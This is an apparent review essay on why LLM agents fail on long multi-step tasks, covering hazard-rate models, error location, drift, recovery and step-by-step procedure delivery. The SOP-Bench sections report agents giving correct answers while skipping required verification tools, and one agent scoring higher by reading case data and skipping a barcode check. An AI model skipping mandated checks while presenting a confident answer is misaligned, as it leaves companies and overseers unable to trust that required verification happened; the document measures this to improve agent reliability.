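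Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the reasoning behind $p^t$ to METR's data, with a minute of human time in place of a step. Ord assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the risk of failing in the next minute is the same however far the agent has got. If $T$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

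$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and $T$ is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour ones. METR estimated $T$ at 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that half-life, a constant hazard rate gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15, and a 99% horizon of 51 seconds.

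Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better, completing about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate would give 6%.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that allows the risk to change during a task:

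$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The risk is constant if $k$ is 1, falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's own, but it gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. We therefore know very little about how long a task agents can complete with the reliability many businesses need.

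The value of $k$ also doesn't establish how risk changes during a task. If half of all tasks carried a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carried 10%, an agent would complete 63% of the ten-minute tasks and 47% of the twenty-minute ones. If every task had the same constant risk, the twenty-minute figure would be the square of the ten-minute one, or about 39%. The risk therefore appears to fall with time, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it is general. Even when one of these curves fits well, the risk within each task could be constant or rising.

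Long tasks may also differ from short ones in more than length. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks shorter than 45 minutes, and no model completed more than 10% of those between 137 and 163 minutes. The agents often failed because they lost track of information across many items or didn't keep it up to date. A longer task probably has more information to track from the start.

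Zhao tested this by giving models the same steps in a short task and a long one. Each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, attempted 100 such problems in two versions, one with 24 steps and one with 48 steps that began with the same 24. It attempted each version of each problem eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

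In a repeat of the experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, the model made an error between steps 19 and 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The earlier steps were identical in both cases, so accumulated errors can't explain the difference. Most of it came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop in accuracy when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps, and about half of that drop came from the longer lists.

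The formula $p^t$ therefore has another weakness: $p$ can depend on the length of the whole task, which also makes METR's data harder to interpret. Zhao used repeated attempts at the same METR tasks to test whether the risk of failure falls during a task and found no evidence that it does. For some leading models, the risk seemed to rise. But Zhao had to assume that the beginning of a long task is as easy as a short task, which was not true of the number problems.

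Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24. Its error rate fell back to about the level of an ordinary 24-step task. A long procedure could benefit from similar breaks where a person or a program can verify the result so far. The result needs checking because an agent that restarts from a wrong value is likely to carry it forward, as Qwen3-8B did with the altered count.

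## Where in a run do errors start, and does the agent recover?

Checking an intermediate result helps most soon after an error, before the agent has built on it, so deciding where to put checks requires knowing where errors usually start. Most of the evidence comes from agents that had to work out the steps themselves, and researchers define the decisive error so differently that they could disagree about where it occurs in the same run.

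### Short-sighted first steps

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that agents reasoning one step at a time tend to make a short-sighted choice early and rarely recover from it. They test this mainly on a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link joins two things, such as a film and its director. The agent starts from something named in a question and follows links to find the answer. Each question came with a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a route to the answer, so missing information can't explain a failure.

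They compared four ways of choosing the next link:

- Single step takes the link that looks most relevant right now.
- Beam search ranks routes by the same scores but keeps the eight best partial routes open.
- Lookahead follows each option two links ahead before choosing.
- FLARE, their own method, simulates 16 routes of up to three links and has a language model compare whole routes. It then takes one step and starts again.

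The table shows each method's results on three sets of questions. A trap is a link that looks good at first but leads away from the answer. The first error is the step where a run leaves every optimal route, and a run recovers if it still reaches the right answer.

| Method | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Took a trap at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1.6 | 5.4% | 55.6% |
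| Beam search | 2.0 | 11.4% | 71.9% |
| Lookahead | 2.8 | 22.4% | 23.6% |
| FLARE | 3.2 | 29.7% | 17.8% |

With single step and beam search, the share of runs still on a correct route fell sharply within the first few steps, and runs with an early error rarely succeeded. Lookahead kept more runs on a correct route for longer and recovered from errors more often, no matter when the first one occurred.

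An error at step 1.6 may already be halfway through the task, since questions in two of the three sets take only one to four links. The trap rates presumably come from questions that contained a trap. They can't describe all the questions, because on one set single step took a trap 51.8% of the time yet answered at least 73.8% of the questions correctly with every model tested.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also forced the first step. When it was correct, all the methods did equally well, and when it was a trap, all failed. This shows that the first step matters a great deal in this environment, though the setup partly explains the result, since a correct first link gives away much of a two-link question and a trap by definition puts the answer out of reach or much further away.

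They also prove that choosing by immediate score can go arbitrarily wrong. Suppose link A scores slightly higher than link B, but A leads nowhere and B leads to a large reward one step later. A single-step agent takes A, and an agent that looks one step further takes B. Looking a fixed distance ahead has the same weakness, though. In a task of $H$ steps, an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead can lose at least

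$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for any one step. With 31 steps and a lookahead of two, the loss is ten times that reward. These are worst cases, and they don't tell us how often real tasks are like this.

The proof is about agents that choose by immediate score. Reasoning in words is not quite the same, because a ReAct agent can write a thought about what will happen three steps later. On ALFWorld, the simulated house, GPT-4o-mini solved 61.3% of 200 games with ordinary ReAct and 77.8% with FLARE, so looking ahead helped a real ReAct agent. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting scored 77.4% without an explicit search, so training can apparently supply much of the same foresight.

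The result applies only partly to agents that follow written procedures, because the procedure's author has already done much of the looking ahead. These agents also can't always simulate what comes next, such as an insurer's reply.

### Bad plans and bad actions

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. They made tasks longer either by inserting steps that the agent could not skip, such as a permission check, or by combining several short tasks into one. For the web and operating-system tasks, they started from tasks that GPT-5-mini could already solve reliably.

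Success fell steeply with length in all four domains. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% at the shortest of four lengths to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the longer ones, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96.3% to 3.7%. But the model wrote its whole plan before the robot arms moved, so these results apply to offline planning.

A language model then assigned each failed run to one of seven causes: planning errors, misread instructions, false assumptions, changes in the environment that the agent missed or couldn't handle, forgotten conditions, lack of memory, and the accumulation of earlier errors. The table combines runs of all lengths, so the shares don't show whether planning errors become more common as tasks get longer.

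| Domain | Success rate | Failed runs | Planning errors | Next most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24.1% | 582 | 74.9% | Environment, 11.3% |
| Operating systems | 40.3% | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instructions, 25.9% |
| Databases | 36.9% | 53 | 79.3% | False assumptions, 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 42.2% | 78 | 94.9% | – |

The term "planning error" covers both bad sub-plans and bad actions. A sub-plan is bad when the agent chooses the wrong steps or puts them in the wrong order, such as deleting a backup before it has finished moving the data. An action is bad when the agent carries out a sound plan incorrectly, such as by using the wrong setting in a command. In the supplier check, approving the supplier before looking up the delivery score would be a bad sub-plan, and looking up the wrong supplier would be a bad action.

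A written procedure should prevent many bad sub-plans but few bad actions. The shares combine the two, so we can't use them to estimate how many of these failures a procedure would have prevented.

The labels are also uncertain. Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The language model's kappa with one human annotator was 0.84, also on 40 runs, or only about six per category.

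Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The overall share of failures from memory, forgetting and false assumptions is given as 27.5%, but the shares for the two models are 20.8% and 6.6%, and an average can't be higher than both of the numbers it combines. One chart also names older models than the text does. It seems safe to conclude that planning errors were common, but not to rely on the exact percentages.

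### Which ability is the bottleneck?

A more direct way to find out what limits an agent is to give it perfect help with one ability and see how much it improves. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues did this in *LUMINA* (2026) with ReAct agents in three simple games, mostly using Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

In one game, the agent must delete items from a list by position, working from left to right. Suppose the list is A, B, C, D, E, counted from 0, and the agent has to remove B and D. It deletes position 1, which removes B and moves D from position 3 to position 2. If the agent forgets this shift, it then deletes position 3 and loses E, which it can't put back. In the other games, the agent searches a tree for a particular value, backtracking at dead ends, or crosses a grid while avoiding holes.

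The researchers offered three kinds of help at each turn. Planning help gave the agent a good next subtask. State help gave it an accurate summary of the current state, such as the contents of the list. History help removed the earlier turns and left only that summary. The researchers compared the gains at difficulty levels where models of each size succeeded about equally often, roughly 30% of the time for the list and tree and 75% for the grid.

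The shorter history helped most with the list, and state help was most useful in the tree, where an agent has to remember which branches it hasn't searched. On the grid, planning help improved results, but the shorter history made them worse. On average over the games, removing the history helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and hurt those with 14 and 32 billion, perhaps because the larger models could make better use of the earlier turns.

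Planning help is fairly close to a written procedure, since both tell the agent what to do next. On the list task, it made little difference to Google's Gemma 3 models, while accurate information about the state helped a lot. Knowing which item to delete is little use to an agent that has lost track of its position. An agent with perfect instructions for working through 200 invoices could also lose its place.

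In some long games, the agent almost never succeeded even though more than 60% of its moves were optimal. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that one wrong deletion is enough to lose the list game. They ran the Qwen models without their built-in thinking mode, so reasoning models might keep track better.

### What drift looks like

Drift is a run's growing departure from its instructions. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, define the start of drift as the first step at which the run no longer matches any correct way of doing the task. An agent that looks up a supplier's delivery score before its financial score is not drifting, because the order of the two lookups doesn't matter.

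*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* illustrates the main forms of drift with short traces. Some were constructed from failure patterns reported elsewhere, so the traces show what each form looks like but not how common it is.

- Losing track of the state: An agent had to add a laundry detergent to a wish list and report the total of a cancelled order. It added the detergent, confirmed that it was on the list, and found the order total of $365.42. It then wrote that it still needed to add a detergent and went off to search for one.
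- Repeating actions: An agent had to open the Video Games category and report the total of a cancelled order. It kept leaving the orders page for the category page. At step 32, it read the total and wrote that it would report it after opening Video Games, which it had already done. It reached the 60-step limit without giving an answer.
- Forgetting a condition: A shopping agent first filtered the products to show only new ones. After a long series of pages, it put a renewed item in the cart, although the instruction to buy new was still in its context.
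- Stopping too soon: An agent saved a list of files to a text file, which printed nothing on the screen, and then created a folder, which also printed nothing. It took the silence to mean that there were no files and answered 0 without opening its own list.

Only the third agent broke an explicit rule. The other three misjudged how far they had got. A procedure can't include that information because it is written before the run starts.

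How hard drift is to correct depends on its cause and on what the agent has done since the drift began. El Hamraoui and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the agent has only read things and the cause was a passing mistake, it can go back to an earlier point and try again. If the cause is still there, such as a misleading document that the agent will open again, it also needs a warning. If the agent has changed something, going back in the conversation does not undo the change, and their system passes the case to a person. They supplied the suspected starting point of the drift, so their tests don't show that software can find it during a run.

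### Do errors come early, late or at branches?

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first decision in each run that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. This first mistake was an error of reasoning or planning in 46% of the runs that went wrong.

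For the software and terminal runs, a language model also judged whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. It classed 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as new, compared with 39% in the last third. Late mistakes were therefore more often the result of earlier ones, though this doesn't mean there were fewer late mistakes.

Mistakes also clustered. In the software runs, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this may be self-conditioning, but a difficult part of a task can also cause several mistakes in a row.

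If these rates held throughout a run, the recovery formula from the previous section would give about 95% correct steps in software and 89% in the terminal. But an agent can go back to taking sensible steps without undoing the damage from earlier errors, and 84.1% of the failed runs ended on a step that annotators had marked as correct.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured where success was lost instead of asking someone to judge it. They took 47 failed attempts by Qwen3.6-27B to fix software bugs, restored the exact state of the computer at various steps, and let the agent continue from each one many times, with an average of 331 new runs per failure. They located the error at the step where the success rate dropped. In one attempt, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded from just before a search that led the agent to the wrong piece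 of code, and none of 32 succeeded from just after it.

The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came before the agent had finished its first edit to the code. Runs had almost no chance of success a median of six steps after that drop. In 30 of the runs, though, no single step accounted for most of the loss. Rahman and colleagues similarly found no clear turning point in about 43% of failed runs.

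The position of the largest drop is only approximate. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure, it found the exact step just 28% of the time. They also could use only the 21 of 150 bugs that the agent fixed on some attempts but not others. Still, a weaker model gave almost the same result, with the largest drop 27% of the way through the run.

On these open-ended tasks, the errors that matter most tend to come in the first third of a run, usually when the agent settles on a wrong explanation or approach. An agent with a written procedure has fewer approaches to choose from. Its errors may be more common at branches and vague steps, and later in long repetitive stretches, where Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy declined. In these studies, the only data on this from written procedures are the labels for the hospital and sentencing manuals, where most failed runs took a wrong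 branch or combined results without checking the whole.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Suppose an agent doing the supplier check writes at the start that a missing score probably means no risk. Later the delivery lookup returns nothing, so the agent enters a zero and approves the supplier. An annotator looking for the first wrong idea would mark the opening thought, and one looking for visible damage would mark the approval. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) looks for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. That could be the opening thought or the zero, depending on whether correcting the thought would have stopped the agent from entering the zero.

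People also disagree when they use the same definition. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) asks annotators for the step that caused a failure, and they chose different steps in 185 of 310 pairs of annotations. The two choices were within five steps of each other in only 31 of those 185 pairs.

Language models also seem to be poor judges of where a run first goes wrong. Shen and colleagues tested 95 steps that four OpenAI models had marked as the first mistake, and at 64 of them the agent's chance of success did not fall. Two of the models also found a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs. A human annotator flagged only one of those ten runs, but when the researchers tested ten steps that this annotator had marked, the chance of success did not fall at five of them.

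The list of causes that a study can assign also affects its results. Wang, Bai and colleagues attributed only 0.1% of operating-system failures, and none in the other domains, to the accumulation of earlier errors. Rahman and colleagues found that most late mistakes followed from earlier ones. The agents in the two studies may still have behaved alike, because the first study labelled each whole run with its nearest cause, while the second labelled each mistake and could therefore record a chain of errors.

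### Do agents recover?

Among the runs in which Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% and never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%. When the agent did acknowledge it, it usually did so after an error message. When there was no visible failure, the agent caught its own mistake in only about one run in seven.

Recovery varied widely with the type of task. Agents fixing software overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the better recovery in software projects to feedback from tests, which reveal errors and confirm repairs. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of runs also differ in their tasks and models.

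It also fits the low recovery rate in the knowledge graph (5.4%), where the agent gets no signal that it has followed the wrong link. That rate therefore doesn't conflict with the 72% recovery rate in software.

Studies that include only failed runs understate how often agents recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems and found that the system detected the fault in a third of them but repaired it in none. A system that had repaired its fault would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that nobody saw the agent recover from the error.

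Starting over can save some runs that would fail if the agent continued. For 30 of their failed runs, Shen and colleagues picked a point where restarting looked better than continuing, after seven steps on average. When they ran the restarts with the remaining steps, 39% succeeded, compared with 26% for continuing. But finding those points took hundreds of extra runs per failure. The researchers calculated that restarting wherever a language model flagged the first mistake would lower overall success by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because it would interrupt runs that were going well.

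Errors are easier to catch when the agent follows a written procedure, because the procedure's author often knows in advance what a correct intermediate result looks like. A program can check that both supplier scores exist before the agent adds them, much as a test checks a software repair. If a score is missing, the program can block the agent from approving the supplier without working out where the agent went wrong.

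## Does handing over one step at a time keep the agent on course?

Software can control one step of a procedure, such as by blocking an approval until both supplier scores exist, or it can control every step by giving the agent one instruction at a time. Schabert and Peters (2026) tested the second approach in *One Step at a Time*, using procedures from Amazon's SOP-Bench. Agents that received the steps one by one were much less likely to skip most of the procedure. But only the smallest of the four models became more accurate, and all four did worse on some procedures with many branches.

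### The same text, whole or in steps

In one setup, the agent's prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, the agent called a tool on a server, which returned only the first step. The agent carried out that step, reported the result in a fixed format and received the next step. The procedure's wording was the same in both setups. Unlike remedies that clear an agent's history, this one hides later steps and keeps earlier steps and results in the context.

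The study covers 15,475 runs on 13 procedures, with four open models: Ministral 3 8B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. SOP-Bench scores only final answers, so Schabert and Peters also logged the tools each agent called. If $N$ is the set of tools a task should need and $C$ is the set the agent called, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C \cap N|}{|N|}$$

A run is adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5. A correct answer from a run below that level is ungrounded. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that were both adherent and correct, while raw accuracy also counts ungrounded answers. The table gives the results in percent for 12 of the procedures, excluding video annotation, which has too many branches for the 0.5 threshold to work.

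| Model | Adherence, whole | Adherence, in steps | Grounded accuracy, whole | Grounded accuracy, in steps | Raw accuracy, whole | Raw accuracy, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76 | 95 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 | 97 | 78.6 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 79.2 |
| GLM 5 | 92 | 99 | 84.8 | 82.0 | 86.9 | 82.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95 | 99 | 85.5 | 83.8 | 87.8 | 84.0 |

Adherence rose for every model, and ungrounded answers fell from 2.1–4.5% of runs to 0.2–0.3%. Ministral, by far the smallest model, gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy. Its raw accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance, so about two-thirds of the grounded gain came from doing the work for answers it would have got right anyway. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of raw accuracy.

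Releasing the steps one at a time also made some models' runs more alike. The share of runs that followed the most common sequence of tools rose by 14 percentage points for DeepSeek and 7 for GLM. The gains for Ministral and Kimi were about 5 points and could be due to chance. When the prompt contained the whole procedure, Ministral's runs that followed it used an average of 20 different tool sequences per procedure. Releasing steps one at a time therefore does less to help a supervisor predict what Ministral will do, although it gets Ministral to follow the procedure nearly as often as the other models.

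The step-by-step runs cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the agent reread the growing conversation at every step. Ministral's cost rose from 0.4 to 1.0 US cents per run and Kimi's from 2.1 to 4.4 cents. Prompt caching, which lowers the price of text the model has already read, would reduce the difference, but Schabert and Peters didn't use it.

### Right answers without the checks

Ungrounded answers were most common on the business-verification procedure, in which a finance company checks another business before dealing with it. With the whole procedure in the prompt, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that skipped the required checks. Even Kimi, the strongest model, skipped them in 34 of its 71 correct runs. The agents presumably judged each business from the details in the request. That can work well on a benchmark, but a fraudulent company can also supply plausible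 details.

When the four models' agents received this procedure in steps, their correct but ungrounded answers fell from 112 to 3. Grounded correct answers rose only from 147 to 175, so total correct answers fell from 259 to 178, out of about 360 runs. The agents got many cases right when they skipped the checks but wrong when they made them. This is odd for a verification procedure, and it may be because the agents misread what the tools returned or because the procedure and its tools don't lead reliably to the reference answer. For a company that must be able to show it made the checks, 175 grounded correct answers are still worth more than 259 correct answers of which only 147 were grounded.

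### Why did branching procedures suffer?

The effect varied greatly between procedures. This table gives grounded accuracy in percent, first with the whole procedure in the prompt and then in steps:

| Procedure | Ministral | DeepSeek | GLM | Kimi | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake website traffic | 6 → 64 | 9 → 68 | 50 → 72 | 52 → 72 | +39.8 |
| Patient registration | 59 → 70 | 88 → 86 | 48 → 100 | 98 → 91 | +13.3 |
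| Business verification | 31 → 40 | 41 → 39 | 50 → 56 | 41 → 59 | +7.6 |
| Customer service | 58 → 70 | 85 → 69 | 92 → 88 | 82 → 76 | −3.4 |
| Referral fraud, harder version | 60 → 38 | 95 → 83 | 94 → 84 | 96 → 85 | −14.0 |
| Video moderation | 60 → 44 | 81 → 59 | 84 → 53 | 83 → 65 | −21.6 |

Handing over one step at a time helped most where agents had often skipped steps, and hurt most on procedures with decision trees, where the right choice at one step can depend on a later rule.

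In the supplier check, for example, suppose the agent receives its four steps one at a time and the delivery lookup returns nothing. The agent reports this, and the server sends step 3, "Add the two scores." The rule about missing scores is in step 4, which the agent hasn't seen. An agent with the whole procedure could go straight to the human reviewer, but this one has to add 62 to a missing score and may enter a zero for it.

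Schabert and Peters found a similar problem in early runs of the customer-service procedure. The agent reached the conditions for escalating a case before those for marking it resolved, so it escalated cases it should have closed. Accuracy was 14 points lower than with the whole procedure in the prompt. Another agent used the step-by-step logs to see where the runs went wrong and put the "resolved" test first, which took less than a minute. This reduced the gap to 4 points.

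A server could also choose the next step from the result of the last one, but Schabert and Peters leave that to future work. For now, anyone releasing a procedure in steps should check that each step makes sense to a reader who has seen only the steps before it. In the supplier check, for example, the rule about missing scores belongs in the lookup steps.

### How much of the improvement is built in?

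Schabert and Peters acknowledge that the setup itself produces part of the fall in ungrounded answers. An agent can't jump to the final answer before the server requests it. The agent could still report an invented result for each step and move on, but the tool logs show that it rarely skipped most of the tools this way.

The definition of adherence is also lenient. It doesn't depend on the order of the calls, their arguments or what the agent did with the results. In the supplier check, an agent that looked up the financial score but not the delivery score would have called one of the two expected lookup tools, for a coverage of 0.5, which counts as adherent.

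Under a stricter standard, which required a run to include every expected tool, releasing the steps one by one lowered adherence for two of the models, from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. This result is hard to interpret because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools that each case requires, and some cases can properly end early. Schabert and Peters tried to infer the lists from correct runs, but whether they used whole-procedure or step-by-step runs, the lists made the other kind of agent look worse. Ungrounded answers fell for Ministral under every definition they tried, but for the larger models the result depended on the definition. There is good evidence that the larger models became less likely to skip most of a procedure, but not that they completed more of it.

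The two setups also differed in more than the timing of the steps, because the step-by-step agents received extra instructions with each step, including one to treat an empty tool result as a success. That instruction may suit a benchmark with simulated tools, but it would be dangerous in the supplier check. Schabert and Peters also corrected the procedures using logs from step-by-step runs on the same tasks they later scored. Both groups received the corrected text, but it fixed problems found in those runs, which may have favoured the step-by-step setup.

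### Writing the procedure more precisely

Both groups used procedures that Schabert and Peters had rewritten. In a separate test with DeepSeek V3.2, they compared the rewritten text with the original. These are average scores over 12 procedures, in percent:

| Version | Raw accuracy | Grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 60.8 | 60.6 |
| Original text with a list of tools | 61.5 | 61.2 |
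| Rewritten text, whole | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Rewritten text, in steps | 78.0 | 77.8 |

Rewriting raised raw accuracy by 21.8 points and grounded accuracy by 17.8. For this model, precise wording mattered far more than whether it received the steps all at once or one at a time.

The new text used the capitalised keywords of internet standards, such as MUST for a requirement and MAY for an option. In early experiments, adding only these keywords made almost no difference. The effective version also specified the tool and parameters for each step, the thresholds for each decision, and what to do in unusual cases. Listing the tools at the end of the original text didn't help much either, so naming the tool within each step seems to matter.

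The original procedures often left such details out. Better models may fill some of these gaps correctly, but they can't apply a company's thresholds unless someone writes them down.

Rewriting the procedures in more precise wording raised the share of DeepSeek's correct answers that were ungrounded from 0.3% to 5.1%, apparently because clear rules let the model work out an answer from the case details without calling the tools. Releasing the rewritten text one step at a time reduced the share to 0.2%. Rewriting and stepwise release therefore complement each other, though the study didn't test stepwise release with the original wording. Some of the gain from rewriting may come from the corrections made on the test tasks, so a company that rewrites its own procedures might gain less.

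### A faulty tool in the benchmark

Schabert and Peters left SOP-Bench's warehouse procedure out of their main results because one of its tools is faulty. An agent inspecting a package is supposed to call a tool that checks whether the barcode matches the order, but the simulated tool reports a match whenever the purchase-order number is even. The answer key's values differ from the tool's in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly would score at most 58.7%.

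DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45% when it received the steps one at a time, and the logs show that it called the barcode tool and acted on the result. It scored 57% with the whole procedure in its prompt, because it read the barcode value from the case data instead of calling the tool. A test that scored only the answers would have ranked the second setup higher, even though the agent skipped the barcode check.

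This also casts doubt on SOP-Bench's own warehouse scores, such as the 65% for Claude 4 Opus with ReAct. If Nandi and colleagues' version had the same fault, that agent probably ignored the tool in some cases too. The fault might also explain why agents did badly on a procedure that human experts rated as fairly easy.

### Letting the procedure branch

A decision graph can also restrict the agent to the next step while allowing for branches. *SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) represents each procedure as a graph whose nodes are actions. Each link between actions either has an "if" condition or always applies. At each point, the agent sees the possible next actions and their conditions, and can call only the tools for those actions. The software uses the agent's choice to move through the graph. At a branch, the agent can therefore compare conditions such as "resolved" and "escalated"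 before it chooses.

Ye and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 in five industries, on 50 customer-service procedures such as handling a conflict between a driver and a passenger. The system made exactly the right calls in 99.8% of runs. An ordinary ReAct agent given the procedure as a bulleted list did so in 67.4% of runs overall and 49.8% of banking runs.

This comparison is less impressive than it looks because the tools take no arguments and the procedures contain no loops, so choosing the right branch is nearly all the agent has to do. Ye and colleagues also refined the procedures by hand until GPT-4 could follow them. They warn that this biases the comparison and say they included ReAct only to show where ordinary agents have difficulty.

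On ALFWorld, the gain was much smaller. GPT-4 solved 88.8% of 134 games with a graph and example runs and 84.3% with ReAct and the same examples, a difference of about six games. Without examples, the graph agent solved 80.6%. It sometimes ignored the graph's instructions. When it had to examine an object under a lamp, for example, it tended to pick up the lamp instead of the object. Limiting the tools can't prevent this kind of error, because both actions use the same tool.

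A graph agent also can't do anything the graph's author left out. If a customer mentions halfway through a refund that the delivery address is wrong, the agent may have no tool to correct it. Someone must also write and maintain a graph for every procedure.

In *Procedural Graphs*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a graph to advise the agent instead. Before each action, a second model reads the part of the graph around the agent's latest step, up to two steps ahead, and writes a short note about what to do next and what to avoid. The agent can ignore the note. Another model revises the graph by comparing successful and failed runs, and keeps a change only if the score on separate test tasks doesn't fall.

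This method ranked first or joint first in 21 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, against seven alternatives built on the same ReAct agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded on 80.0% of the tau-bench customer-service tasks, compared with 72.2% for plain ReAct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 86.6% to 93.3% on ALFWorld but didn't improve on HotpotQA. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, though the overall pattern probably isn't. The agent keeps almost all its flexibility, but because the method only gives advice, a company can't rely on it to ensure that a required check takes place.

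### One model call for each step

In Schabert and Peters' setup, the agent still accumulates a long conversation. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) instead gives every step to a fresh model call. Its system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no built-in reasoning. Each call received only the solution method, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

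The system asked for the same move several times until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and there is only one plausible wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the chance of completing all $s$ steps correctly is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

A model that is 99% accurate per step and answers each step once has practically no chance of completing a million steps. If it instead answers each step repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes, the chance rises to about 34%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs a lead only a few votes larger.

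MAKER also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate was around one in a thousand for short answers but about one in ten for very long ones, in which the model's reasoning had often become confused. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them led to more steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

Voting depends on the right answer being more common than any wrong one. Pushkin and Abbé showed that this condition fails on Checkers Jumping, where models consistently miscount long rows of pieces at a few positions. On one such step, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer in 78 of 100 attempts, so more votes would make the wrong move more likely to win. Because each call sees only the current position, later calls cannot detect an earlier mistake.

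Their own system, LEAD, lets the model look further ahead. It first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers match. If they differ, it prompts the model to write out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the remaining sequences.

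This helps because a move can be easier when the model has also worked through the moves before it. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right in half of its attempts when it started from that position, but in every attempt when it started two moves earlier. With 12 pieces of each colour, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 16% of runs with one call per move and voting, and in 56% with LEAD. LEAD used about 5.6 million tokens per solution, or roughly 33,000 for each of the 168 moves, compared with 1.3 million per solution for voting. If the answers to the opening question are unanimous but wrong, LEAD accepts the error too.

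Numbering the pieces may be an easier remedy. Pushkin and Abbé suspect it would prevent much of the miscounting, since models make fewer errors of this kind with the Tower of Hanoi's numbered disks. They didn't test this, but numbering the pieces is similar to rewriting a procedure to make it harder to misread.

Both systems need someone to divide the task in advance and decide what information each call needs. In a puzzle, the current position is enough, but a call in a business procedure may need a customer's earlier remark that nobody thought to pass on. Voting also can't correct a wrong value from a tool, because every call would receive the same value.

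### Turning repeated runs into programs

A company that carries out the same procedure thousands of times may not need an agent to work through it each time. Several systems turn an agent's successful runs into a program that calls a model only for decisions that can't be coded.

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) represents the program as a graph with three kinds of step. Code handles calculations and tool calls, a model picks from a fixed list of options when judgement is needed, and a model writes free text only when neither of the other two kinds of step is enough. Free text can never determine which step comes next.

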